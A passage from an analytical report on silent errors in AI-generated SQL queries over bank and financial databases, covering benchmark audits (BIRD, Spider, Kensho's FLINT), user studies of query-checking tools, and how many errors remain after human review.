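|---|---|---|
| E | 100,000 | USD |
| F | 100,000 | JPY |

At an assumed rate of 150 yen to the dollar, the accounts together hold about $100,667. A model that adds the balances without using `currency` gets almost twice that total. A model that converts them still needs the approved definition to specify which day's rate to use.

Missing values alter averages in a less obvious way:

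| account_id | balance |
|---|---|
| G | 100,000 |
| H | 50,000 |
| I | null |

Suppose two of three accounts have balances totaling 150,000 and the third has a null balance. SQL's `AVG` skips nulls, so it divides 150,000 by two and returns 75,000. If the bank leaves the field blank for an empty account, the correct average is 50,000, because the third account should count as zero. If the null means that a balance failed to load, the average of all three accounts is unknown, and 75,000 describes only two of them. A reviewer can't tell from the table alone which case applies.

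Joint accounts distort averages and counts as well as sums. The North region has three accounts and four customers:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Total balance divided by accounts | 66,667 |
| Total balance divided by customers | 50,000 |
| `AVG(balance)` over the joined rows | 75,000 |

The last figure counts A twice, so it is neither the average for accounts nor the average for customers. Counting the joined rows also gives the wrong number of accounts, four. This matches the number of customers only because nobody in the ledger has two accounts. If customer 3 held both B and C, the join would still have four rows, but there would be three customers.

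### The Czech bank in BIRD

BIRD, the public test set from the previous section, includes a database from a Czech bank whose records begin in 1993. UNC-Charlotte's *Credit Card Analysis of Czech Bank* (2002) lists 4,500 accounts, 5,369 clients and 5,369 rows in `disp`, the table that links them. It also explains that one client can have several accounts and that several clients can use one account.

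Of those links, 4,500 belong to owners, according to a count in the blog post *Bank Loan Default Prediction with Pandas and Seaborn (Part 1)*. The remaining 869 belong to other people with access to an account. A query that joins `account` to `disp` and counts the rows therefore gives 5,369 accounts, 19% too many. Keeping only the owners corrects the total for the Czech data, but it would not for a bank that records both spouses as owners.

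The relationship manager's question would be harder here than in the small ledger, because the `account` table has no balance column. The `trans` table stores the balance after each of its 1,056,320 transactions, about 235 per account. A correct total adds the balance from each account's last transaction up to the chosen date. A plain `SUM(balance)` adds every balance recorded for each account, old and new.

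The `district_id` column is another source of error. It appears in both `account` and `client`, so it looks like a key for joining them, but in `account` it gives the branch's location and in `client` the client's address. In *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, a study done with the Swedish bank SEB, Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) checked BIRD's 106 development questions about this database and found errors in 22 of the reference queries. One faulty query joined clients to accounts by district, which matched accounts with the wrong people.

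If clients and accounts were spread evenly across the 77 districts, each district would have about 70 clients and 58 accounts. Joining them by district would pair every client with every account in the same district, producing around 314,000 rows, compared with 5,369 real links. A sum over those rows would probably look absurd, but a query that returned one client's account could look normal.

These errors were in the answer key, not a model's output, so people who write SQL for a test set also lose track of what a row represents. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a related source of mistakes in another BIRD database, where one student-club event can have several rows in the budget table.

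*Lucy* (2024) presents a system meant to handle such relationships. It records that clients and accounts connect through `disp`. One of the paper's examples asks for the total of all taxes and surcharges. Each payment can consist of several amounts, and each amount is either a tax or a surcharge. GPT-4's query joined the tax and surcharge tables to the same amount, so it matched only amounts that were both a tax and a surcharge. Since no amount is both, the query would have found none even with its other faults fixed.

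The query that the paper prints as correct also appears to be wrong. If a payment consists of a tax of 10 and a surcharge of 5, the answer should be 15. The printed query pairs each amount with itself and with the other, which makes four rows. It then adds both amounts in every row, for a total of 60.

### What went wrong in 174 silent failures

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, provide one of the few breakdowns of silent errors by cause. They put 500 questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and ran its queries on an Oracle database containing TPC-H, a standard set of invented sales and supply records. Their system, SAL, gives the model the names of relevant tables and columns and then checks that every column in the query exists.

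| | Without table descriptions | With SAL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 11 | 313 |
| Error message | 488 | 13 |
| Wrong result, no error message | 1 | 174 |

SAL made the model far more useful, but it also caused many failures that used to be visible to produce no error, because a query with valid column names runs even if its logic is wrong.

Mishra and colleagues estimate from the output of the 174 silent failures that 60–70% (about 104 to 122 queries) were errors of aggregate scope, meaning that the query left out a column it should have grouped by or aggregated at the wrong level of detail. They attribute 15–20% to wrong joins and 15–20% to filters that the model dropped or reversed. These shares are not counts of causes established query by query, and fan traps do not have their own category.

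The shares may well be different at a bank, because the test used an older model and invented data and was run only once. The comparison with the reference results was also so strict that differences in formatting or rounding could have counted as errors. The link with difficulty is clearer, as the model answered 191 of the 200 simple and medium questions correctly but only 122 of the 300 complex ones. When the system told the model that a result was wrong and let it try again, the model corrected none of the 174 wrong results.

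### When the answer is a list

Employees also ask for lists of accounts to act on, such as those due a refund. If the query is faulty, every wrong row in the list affects a particular customer. The same fault may not matter in a total, because errors can offset one another or be too small to change a decision. For example, a board would probably make the same decision if the North region's balance were 0.1% too high.

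Suppose the bank owes a refund of 20 on each of A, B and C. A faulty query doubles A and misses B:

| Account | Refund due | Refund paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The payment file has the expected number of rows and the expected total, but two of the three accounts have received the wrong amount. The duplicate is easy to remove by applying `DISTINCT` to account numbers, but this does not restore B. `DISTINCT` failed on balances because two accounts can hold the same sum, whereas each account number identifies only one account.

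Omissions are harder to catch, because someone reading a list sees only what is on it. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for errors in test sets, gives an example from the Czech bank. The question asks for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. Several accounts qualify, but the reference query ends with `LIMIT 1`, which makes the database return only one row. That account meets the conditions, so checking it against the customer's file would reveal nothing wrong.

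Even when a list contains the right accounts, it can link them to the wrong people. The join by district could lead the bank to send one client's account details to another, and the faulty query on the daily holder lists could lead it to send a statement to someone who has left a joint account, perhaps after a divorce. The bank can reissue a report with a corrected total, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a client's details. A customer who receives the wrong letter may complain, but one whom the query left off a refund list may never learn that the bank owed her money.

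## How often generated queries are wrong

The test closest to everyday use in finance comes from Kensho. Sehanobish and colleagues took six months of logged queries from the company's data service, removed duplicates and chose 359 questions of varied type and difficulty. FLINT, which Kensho built for this data, got about a third of them wrong. Seven general text-to-SQL methods running on the same language model each got more than half wrong.

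Of the questions, 221 are about Financials, a database with 24 tables on company accounts, share prices and similar market data. The other 138 are about Transactions, which has 18 tables on takeovers, share buybacks and other deals. Correct queries need between five and six joins on average and sometimes 13, compared with averages of 1.2 and 1.8 for the public test sets Spider and BIRD. Neither Kensho database holds customer accounts, so the error rates may not carry over to a bank's own records.

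Database experts wrote a reference query for each question. A generated query that failed to run scored zero. For the rest, software compared the structure of the two queries, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of joins, and then compared their results. These steps settled about 60% of the comparisons. A language model judged the others from the question and the two results. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with three. If the model is wrong in 6% of the 40% of comparisons it judged, the scores could be off by about 2.4 percentage points.

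| System | Financials | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| ReFoRCE | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| FlexSQL | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| CHESS (ten candidate queries) | 35.6% | 49.6% |
| DIN-SQL | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| MAC-SQL | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| DAIL-SQL | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Chase-SQL | 16.3% | 21.0% |

FLINT's 95% intervals are 62.4% to 74.5% on Financials and 56.9% to 72.6% on Transactions. At least 99% of each system's queries ran, so nearly all the wrong answers were silent errors.

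All the systems used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Given only the table descriptions and the right company numbers, the model scored 12.7% on one database and 15.9% on the other. Adding three similar questions with their queries raised the scores to 38.0% and 42.8%, better than five of the seven general methods on each database.

Kensho had an interest in the outcome, since it built the winning system, FLINT, and adapted the others to its databases. Some of its choices helped the competitors, such as giving FLINT's tool for looking up codes to DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL. But it ran Chase-SQL, which came last, without a step in its original design that finds relevant values in the database. The size of FLINT's lead is therefore less certain than the fact that FLINT often fails. FLINT's score may also overstate its accuracy, because the test included only questions for which an expert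 could write a query.

### Codes a model cannot guess

Most of the general methods' wrong answers involved a numeric code. Suppose an analyst asks for a company's quarterly EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The query needs these two conditions, among others:

```sql
WHERE periodTypeId = 2
  AND dataItemId = 42
```

Period type 2 means quarterly and data item 42 means EBITDA. The table definitions don't give these meanings, just as they don't for the codes for Nvidia's revenue. If the model writes 1 for the period type, the query returns annual EBITDA, which could be about four times the quarterly figure the analyst wanted.

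For each of seven general methods, Sehanobish and colleagues report the share of wrong answers whose query lacked at least one of the codes in the reference query. On Financials, the share ranged from 64% for CHESS to 96% for Chase-SQL, with MAC-SQL and FlexSQL second lowest at 76%. On Transactions, it ranged from 46% to 94%. The paper also gives a range of 76–96% for errors that involve wrong codes, without defining it. This is probably the Financials range without CHESS, since the figures match.

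A query with a wrong code can have other faults too, so neither range shows that the code alone caused the failure. The check for codes also seems to count some correct queries as having wrong codes. ReFoRCE answered 46.6% of the Financials questions correctly, but only 24% of its queries passed the check. Some of the queries that failed it may have filtered on the name of a measure instead of its code number, which can give the same result.

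The researchers got better evidence by replacing FLINT's lookup step with a fixed list of common codes. The list covered about 78% of the queries, but accuracy fell from 68.8% to 54.8% on Financials and from 65.2% to 33.3% on Transactions.

DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL could look up possible codes, but only 21–29% of their queries contained all the right ones. Their prompts lacked Kensho's rules for choosing between similar items, such as total revenue and net revenue, and for filling in details that users leave out. At Kensho, for instance, "revenue" means annual revenue unless the question names another period. A model can't work out that convention from the database.

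### FLINT's remaining errors

FLINT gave 117 wrong answers. In 71 of them it chose the right tables but the wrong columns, and in 16 it chose the wrong tables. In the other 30 it had the right tables and columns but filtered or aggregated the data incorrectly.

Some column errors were harmless because the query returned the right values and only added or left out a column the user didn't need. When the team counted these answers as correct, accuracy rose to about 85% on Financials and 76% on Transactions. Roughly 66 of the 359 answers (18%) still had a real error, though Kensho was judging its own system's mistakes. Other column errors mattered because they gave the user the wrong value. A query about a "stock price", for example, could return the adjusted closing price (which allows for events such as share splits) when the user wanted the last closing price.

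FLINT was not reliably more accurate on simple questions. On Financials, it correctly answered 64% of the questions that needed one to three joins, 75% of those that needed four to six, and 54% of the hardest group. The simplest group had only 22 questions, so the difference between 64% and 75% could be chance. But FLINT sometimes added a needless join or currency conversion to a simple request, so answers to simple questions still need review.

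### Errors in the public answer keys

Scores on public test sets are much higher. *SALUS* reports leading scores above 80% on BIRD and above 90% on Spider 2.0, a newer set that uses large, realistic databases. These scores measure agreement with reference queries, many of which are wrong.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (January 2026) reports an audit by four researchers at the University of Illinois. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development questions. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one version of Spider 2.0, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%). The Spider figure is based on the reference queries from August 2025, which the maintainers have since updated.

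The four researchers first had an AI agent run test queries on each database and report possible faults. Two of them independently checked every flagged example, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 flags in BIRD Mini-Dev and 70 of 79 in Spider 2.0-Snow. They also looked for similar faults in other examples and, for BIRD, added errors from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise. People made the final decisions, but they did not review every unflagged example in the same way, so they may have missed some errors.

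The audit also counted ambiguous questions and unclear requests for output as errors. It found these problems in 78 of the faulty BIRD examples and 18 of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. The most common fault in both sets was a misunderstanding of the tables or data. For instance, four Spider reference queries created duplicate rows when they combined or expanded data and did not remove them.

Another four Spider queries selected records between two dates but left out most of the last day, because the database treated the end date as midnight at the start of that day. A bank that made the same mistake in a query for March payments would leave out nearly everything paid on 31 March.

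### What happened when researchers corrected the answers

To see how much these errors affect scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and corrected the 48 that had faults, changing reference queries, questions and background notes. For six examples, they also changed the database so that a faulty query would no longer return the right result by luck. They then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions.

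Faulty answer keys had made most of these systems look worse than they were. After the corrections, twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first. CodeS fell from 56% to 52%, and the original leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh.

The same error in the answer key could help one system and hurt another. On two questions, the reference query left out `DISTINCT` and counted some items more than once. CodeS made the same mistake, so its answers originally counted as correct, while CHESS counted properly and received no credit until the researchers fixed the key.

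Clearer questions also helped. Of the 26 CHESS answers that changed from wrong to right, 14 came from examples in which the researchers had corrected the question or its background notes as well as the query. With a sample of only 100 questions, the 95% interval around CHESS's new score runs from roughly 72% to 87%, so its exact rank is uncertain.

CHESS was also one of the seven general methods in Kensho's test, where it scored 35.6% and 49.6%. Kensho's test and BIRD were set up differently, so the scores are not directly comparable. But correcting BIRD's answers widened the gap between CHESS's scores on the two tests, which suggests that errors in BIRD's answer key do not explain why CHESS did poorly on financial data.

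### How many BIRD answers are wrong

*SALUS* gives a lower estimate of the errors in BIRD, about 37% of the development set, and estimates 27% for the original Spider. Its software has four language models answer each question, compares their queries and results with the reference, and learns which signals are reliable without using human verdicts. On a random sample of 200 BIRD questions that people had checked, it found 91% of the faulty examples, but about one in five of its warnings was false.

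The human check of those 200 questions found 68 faulty examples, or 34%. BIRD's maintainers released a revised version in November 2025 that left 47 of the 68 unchanged. Earlier audits that *SALUS* cites put the error rate in BIRD's development set between 7% and 50%. They used different methods and definitions of an error, so no single figure is definitive. Across a wider set of 298 examples, two annotators using the same instructions gave the same verdict on 86%, and their supervisors resolved the rest.

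These errors are large compared with the score differences between leading systems. The team calculated that BIRD's development set cannot reliably distinguish two systems whose scores are within about five percentage points of each other. It could not distinguish the first-place system from the next 20.

A high score can include credit for matching wrong references. If 37% of the references are wrong, only 63% of the questions have a correct one, so a system that scores 80% must have matched a wrong reference on at least 17% of all the questions. Some of those matches may still be acceptable answers, because a faulty reference can return the right figure on today's data and an ambiguous question can have more than one reasonable answer. But a buyer cannot assume that a score of 80% means 80% of the answers are right.

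### Answers marked wrong for an extra column

Strict marking can also make a useful answer look like a failure. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026) put ten BIRD questions to 11 models 50 times each. Of the 5,500 answers, 930 did not match the reference result. The researchers checked these by hand and recorded 1,730 errors, since one answer could have several. In 627 cases, the result contained the expected data plus one or more columns nobody had asked for. More than three quarters of those results had only one extra column.

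One question asked which year had the most motor races. Claude Opus 4.5 returned the year and the number of races, and the standard measure counted this as wrong because the reference returned only the year. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to match the reference in 50 of its 500 answers, and this question probably accounts for all 50. A rule that ignores the extra column could reduce the apparent error rate from 10% to zero.

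Eizaguirre and colleagues propose counting answers with extra columns as valid but penalizing them for the additional data, reasoning that an experienced user can delete a column. This is less safe for the relationship manager, who might see two balances side by side and copy the wrong one into the board paper. If a file goes straight to a payment system, an extra column could cause the system to reject the file or read the wrong field. A firm should record extra columns separately and decide for each use whether they matter. The study's ten questions were hand-picked, and the researchers warn against treating the results as absolute.

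### Newer models on financial databases

Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer a current model, so the best systems may now do better than Kensho's scores suggest. High scores on the public BIRD and Spider benchmarks don't show how far the gap has closed, because most of their questions don't require a model to find the meaning of numeric codes across a dozen or more reference tables. A fair comparison would run a newer model on the same financial questions, with the same reference answers and lookup tools.

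Kensho's results suggest that a better model could fix some query errors but not others. With the model unchanged, accuracy on Financials rose from 12.7% with table descriptions alone to 68.8% with the full FLINT system. Much of that gain came from information about the data and examples of correct queries. A stronger model might search the reference tables more thoroughly, especially if it is allowed more exploratory queries. MAC-SQL was limited to five and often used them up before finding every code in a complex question. But even a newer model can't determine which of two revenue measures a firm prefers unless someone has written that down.

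### What a firm has to measure for itself

A bank that wants to know how often its system is wrong needs to test it on the bank's own questions and data. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that public tests can help a firm compare models but cannot justify putting a system into use. The paper comes from Prometeia, which validates AI systems for financial institutions. It reports no experiments and deals mostly with systems that search documents or use software tools, but its advice also applies to text-to-SQL.

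The firm first has to decide what counts as an acceptable answer. A regional balance might have to match the approved definition exactly, and a list of accounts due a refund could fail if it omits one customer. Experts then write the reference queries. The audits of BIRD and Spider are a good reason to have a second expert check these queries on data that includes joint accounts, late refunds and other cases where a faulty query would return a different figure from a correct one.

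An average over all the questions can hide a serious weakness:

| Type of question | Share of requests | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current balances | 80% | 95% |
| Month-end balances | 20% | 50% |
| All requests | 100% | 86% |

In this invented example, a manager who sees only the 86% figure might approve the system for board papers, which rely on the month-end balances it gets wrong half the time. Payzun and colleagues recommend reporting results by category and describing the worst failures. The firm should also count silent errors separately from queries that fail to run, because employees can see when a query fails.

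The share of correct answers also depends on how often staff ask each question. Kensho removed duplicates, so its 68.8% describes a varied set of questions, and the share in a normal working day could be higher or lower. A firm with usage logs can calculate both figures.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate, which is close to 3/n for large n. After 50 correct answers out of 50, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. To support a claim of less than about 1%, the firm would need around 300 correct answers in a row for each category where it wants to make that claim.

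The result applies only to the system the firm tested. Payzun and colleagues advise treating a new model, prompt or tool as a controlled change. The firm should then rerun questions the old version answered correctly, along with known failures and high-risk cases. It has to compare the answers one by one, because the average score stays the same if an update fixes ten answers and breaks ten others.

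## Whether staff can catch a wrong answer

To notice a silent error, a person needs to have some idea of what the figure should be, know the approved definition, see how the system computed the answer, and have time to check it.

If the chat window shows that customers in the North hold 300,000, and the relationship manager remembers about 200,000 from last month's report, she'll probably question it. Her memory won't help with a total that is 4% too high, or with a question she has never asked before. The query with the wrong status code returned exactly 200,000, so she would find that result reassuring.

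She probably knows part of the definition. After years of working with clients, she may understand what the board means by "deposits" better than a database analyst does, but she is less likely to know whether the bank counts a joint account in full in each holder's region.

A banker usually can't check how an answer was computed, because she can't read the SQL even if the product shows it. She also has little time to check, since speed is one of the main reasons to use these tools. If she asks forty questions a day and spends three minutes checking each answer, the checks take two hours.

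### Reviewers who can read SQL

The bank could have people who know SQL check the answers, but they miss errors too. For *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 professionals and graduate students who knew SQL through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly assigned ten to each of two tools. One group wrote SQL by hand in the Snowflake data warehouse. The other used a commercial text-to-SQL product running on GPT-4o, called SQL-LLM in the paper to keep the vendor anonymous. The product suggested tables and wrote a query, which the user could edit in a panel before running it.

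Both groups answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, using the same data. Each question came with a hint that named the columns and operations to use. One hint explained "most orders" as `MAX(COUNT(order_id))`. Employees don't get such hints at work, so the test removed much of the ambiguity they would face.

| | SQL-LLM | SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
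| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

In the researchers' main statistical model, SQL-LLM reduced the time per question by an estimated 31%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 51%. It is unclear whether the tool made people much less accurate or made no difference. With only ten people in each group, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 39 points worse with SQL-LLM to 2 points better (p = 0.08).

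One SQL-LLM user's system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the scores are 50% and 64% (p = 0.14). The first version of the paper reported an accuracy result in the tool's favour, but the researchers could not trace it to graded answers. When they regraded every submitted query from the raw data, the result reversed.

Many of the wrong answers came without warning, from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. These accounted for 34 of the 65 wrong answers in the SQL-LLM group and 26 of the 43 in the other group. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21. The users could read the query on the screen, but the number 39 does not look wrong in itself.

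(The hint for that question was flawed. Taken literally, it left out one author whom the reference answer included. If the literal answers count as correct, the scores become 47% and 68%, with p = 0.05.)

### Satisfied users with wrong answers

Participants recorded themselves thinking aloud. Eleven recordings were clear enough to analyse, four of them from SQL-LLM users. Two analysts marked each positive remark, such as "okay, looks good", and the researchers compared the remarks with the grades.

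| | Correct, with a positive remark | Correct, without one |
|---|---|---|
| SQL-LLM | 57% | 38% |
| SQL by hand | 65% | 67% |

Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.43 and p = 1.0). Among SQL-LLM users, 10 of the 23 tasks with a positive remark ended in a wrong answer. Some of these remarks may have been about an intermediate step rather than the final result, because the analysts did not separate the two.

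Users' confusion seemed to be a better guide to whether an answer was right. SQL-LLM users answered 31% of questions correctly when they expressed confusion and 67% when they didn't. For those writing SQL by hand, the figures were 57% and 88%. A team leader might therefore learn more by asking the relationship manager what confused her than by asking whether she is happy with the number. The sample was small, so this is only a suggestion, but the question takes little time to ask.

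Participants in both groups looked up tables or columns on nearly every task, whether they got it right or wrong, so evidence of checking did not identify the correct answers.

Ipeirotis and Zheng did not test anyone who didn't know SQL and make no claim about such users. They also paid every participant a fixed $100, so participants lost nothing by accepting a doubtful answer. Next, they most want to study how many errors users catch when the errors are deliberately planted in the queries. They can't tell from their current figures, because they did not record the model's first query and so don't know how often users corrected a bad one or spoiled a good one.

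### Translating the query back into English

Other researchers have built tools for people who can't read SQL. An early one, NaLIR, described in Li and Jagadish's *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* (2014), shows how it has matched the words of a question to the database and lets the user change a match from a menu. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with NaLIR, compared with 56 using a search page with filters. The tool helped people ask complex questions, but the figures don't measure how often they noticed a wrong answer.

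*DIY* (Debug-It-Yourself, 2021) describes a tool for checking queries. The tool splits a query into smaller ones and shows the result of each on a small sample database. In an exploratory study, participants checked queries by reading the steps and editing the sample data, though some struggled with the explanations of joins.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, point out that the DIY study reported no objective measures such as completion rates. They tested DIY against their own tool, STEPS, which uses fixed rules to translate each part of a query into English, in the order in which the database carries it out. For the faulty North query, the explanation would read roughly like this:

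1. Merge the data in `accounts` and `holders`.
2. Keep the records where the region is North.
3. Return the sum of the balances.

If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it in English, and STEPS changes the matching part of the query. Since rules produce the text, it should describe the query faithfully. But all three steps sound reasonable to the relationship manager, and she can't see from them that the merge repeats account A.

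*SQLucid* (2024), a later tool from the same group, also shows the data behind each step. Pointing at a column name in the explanation highlights that column in the table, and clicking a step shows its result. After step 2, the relationship manager would see account A twice, each time with 100,000. She might well spot that among four rows, but in a table of several thousand she would have to know what to look for.

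### How well the explanations worked

The tests of STEPS and SQLucid followed almost the same plan. Each participant used the new tool and two others, DIY and MISP, and had ten minutes with each to answer up to eight questions from Spider. MISP is an older system that asks the user questions about parts of the query. The STEPS study had 24 participants, ten of whom had never used SQL. The SQLucid study had 30, half of them with no SQL experience.

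| | MISP | DIY | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS study: questions completed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| STEPS study: correct, of those completed | 57% | 68% | 86% |
| SQLucid study: questions completed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| SQLucid study: correct, of those completed | 56% | 67% | 85% |

In the SQLucid study, people who had never used SQL averaged 5.4 correct answers with SQLucid, close to the experts' 5.9. There were only five experts, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. The participants new to SQL did much better with SQLucid than with DIY (3.3) or MISP (1.6).

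SQLucid's first query was right for 48% of the questions, so participants must have found and fixed many errors. But 15% of the queries they accepted as finished were still wrong, about one per person in ten minutes. Their average confidence in the final queries was 6.4 out of 7.

A further test with eight people suggests that adding highlighting and intermediate results to the written explanation affected speed and confidence more than accuracy. With the explanation alone, participants completed 4.9 questions and got 81.6% right. With all three, they completed 6.4, got 84.3% right, and were most confident. Bank staff using all three could produce more answers per hour and doubt each one less, while getting almost the same share wrong.

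The paper's first author also worked through 100 questions with SQLucid and got 89 right. Some of the failures came from misunderstanding the data. In one, the query filtered for citizenship "French", while the table stored "France". A person who opens that column can see the mismatch, but if a column contains only status codes 1 and 2, they can't tell from the display what the codes mean.

A simpler aid turns the generated query back into a question. In a student report from the Swiss university ZHAW, von Däniken describes earlier work in which users judged whether that question meant the same as their own. Their judgements were a good guide to whether the output was correct. This should help when a query uses the wrong measure or omits a filter. It probably wouldn't expose the fan trap, because the correct and faulty North queries could both become "What is the total balance of accounts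 with a holder in the North?"

### Why another experiment found no benefit

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, report a less encouraging experiment by several of the same researchers. They had first presented it at a conference in March 2023 as *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair*. Each of 26 participants spent 45 minutes repairing faulty queries. Nine had little or no experience of SQL, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced. For each query, the software randomly offered one of three aids or none:

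| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Dialogue with a chatbot (MISP) | 53% | 129 seconds |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) could easily be due to chance. Ning and colleagues think the aids looked better in earlier evaluations because those used simpler errors. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the contrast with STEPS and SQLucid, since all three studies drew on Spider and only Ning and colleagues left out its hardest questions.

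The tools and the comparisons probably matter more. The earlier experiment did not include STEPS or SQLucid, which let users rewrite, add or delete a step. DIY lets users choose a replacement for a wrong column from a menu, but not add a missing clause. Most participants found DIY useful for locating errors, but half did not find it useful for repairing them. The comparison in the earlier experiment was also harder to beat because participants could always edit the SQL themselves, whereas the STEPS study did not allow direct editing with any of its tools.

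The studies also differed in how many of the first queries were correct. Someone who accepted every first query would have been right about half the time in the SQLucid study, but never in the experiment by Ning and colleagues, where every query was wrong from the start. DIY's scores of 56% in one study and 67% in the other therefore don't mean that it worked worse in the study with the lower score.

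The analysis may have hidden a benefit of the aids, because the researchers counted a query as direct editing if the participant ignored the aid and edited the SQL by hand. Experts used the step-by-step explanation on only 53% of the queries where it was available, compared with 86% for novices. The direct-editing group therefore included extra queries from experts, who may have done better with any tool.

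The researchers also removed queries that a participant left unchanged, which made up less than 10% of the data. This limits what a bank can learn about review from the experiment, because the results omit any case where someone accepted a faulty query that looked right, which is exactly the mistake a reviewer must avoid. The participants also knew that their job was to repair errors, whereas the relationship manager doesn't know which of her answers contain one.

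The studies give some reason to show non-technical staff a step-by-step explanation they can correct, but not to rely on it as the only check. The supporting evidence comes from the group that built the tools, and SQLucid's participants were all university students working on public test questions rather than their own employer's figures.

### When a wrong explanation sounds convincing

In many chat systems, the model itself writes the explanation of an answer. The relationship manager might read that the system "added the balance of each account once", although the query counted account A twice. That explanation could make her less likely to catch the error than if she had seen only the number.

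*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found this effect in fact-checking. The researchers recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a set designed to mislead. The participants were split into five groups of 16, and each group got a different kind of help. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

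| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no evidence. Reading the passages was safer but took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. The two methods were about equally accurate across all claims, at 73% and 74%, so the overall figures don't show the risk of relying on explanations when ChatGPT is wrong.

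Adding the passages to the explanation did not reliably solve the problem. People who had both took the time to read them but still did worse on ChatGPT's errors than people who had only the passages. A bank that shows a model's explanation next to the source data could have the same problem. Arguments for both sides reduced the harm when ChatGPT was wrong but made people less accurate when it was right.

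The experiment used an old model, general-knowledge claims and people with no professional interest in the answer. A banker may have a much better idea of what her figures should be. But when participants overruled a wrong explanation, their most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. An explanation of a double-counted balance can be consistent and still false. Explaining a query with fixed rules, as STEPS does, seems safer than letting the model describe its own work, although these studies did not compare the two.

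### How many errors remain after review

A firm can estimate how many errors remain after review from the system's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch. As an illustration, assume that 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, slightly fewer than the third that Kensho's system got wrong. Assume also that a reviewer catches half of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
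|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Good answers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

Of the 815 approved answers, 150 are wrong, or about 18%. The reviewer has caught half of the errors, but the error rate has not fallen by half, because rejecting answers also makes the approved group smaller. In general:

Share of approved answers that are wrong = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

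Here e is the share of answers that are wrong before review, c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer catches, and r is the share of correct answers the reviewer rejects. The formula divides the number of wrong answers that pass review by the number of all answers that pass.

Keeping r at 5% and changing the other two assumptions gives:

| Wrong before review | Share caught | Wrong among approved answers |
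|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 31% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% |
| 30% | 80% | 8% |
| 30% | 98% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% | 3% |

If a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers, 60 of the 725 answers she approves are still wrong. If she catches none, the approved answers have a slightly higher error rate than the original set, because she also rejects some correct ones. To get the error rate down to about 1%, a reviewer would have to catch almost every wrong answer.

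In the fact-checking experiment, people who had only ChatGPT's explanation to go on caught 35% of its errors and rejected 13% of its correct verdicts. If a bank's reviewers did the same with 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, about 24% of the answers they approved would be wrong. The rates in a bank could differ, but these results are a reason not to assume that a human check removes most errors.

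Making the system more accurate can help more than making the reviewer more careful. A reviewer who catches half the errors leaves 2.5% of answers wrong if the system gets 5% wrong, while one who catches 80% leaves 6% wrong if the system gets 30% wrong. This assumes that the catch rate doesn't fall as the system improves. But a reviewer who rarely finds an error may stop looking closely, and the remaining errors may be harder to see.

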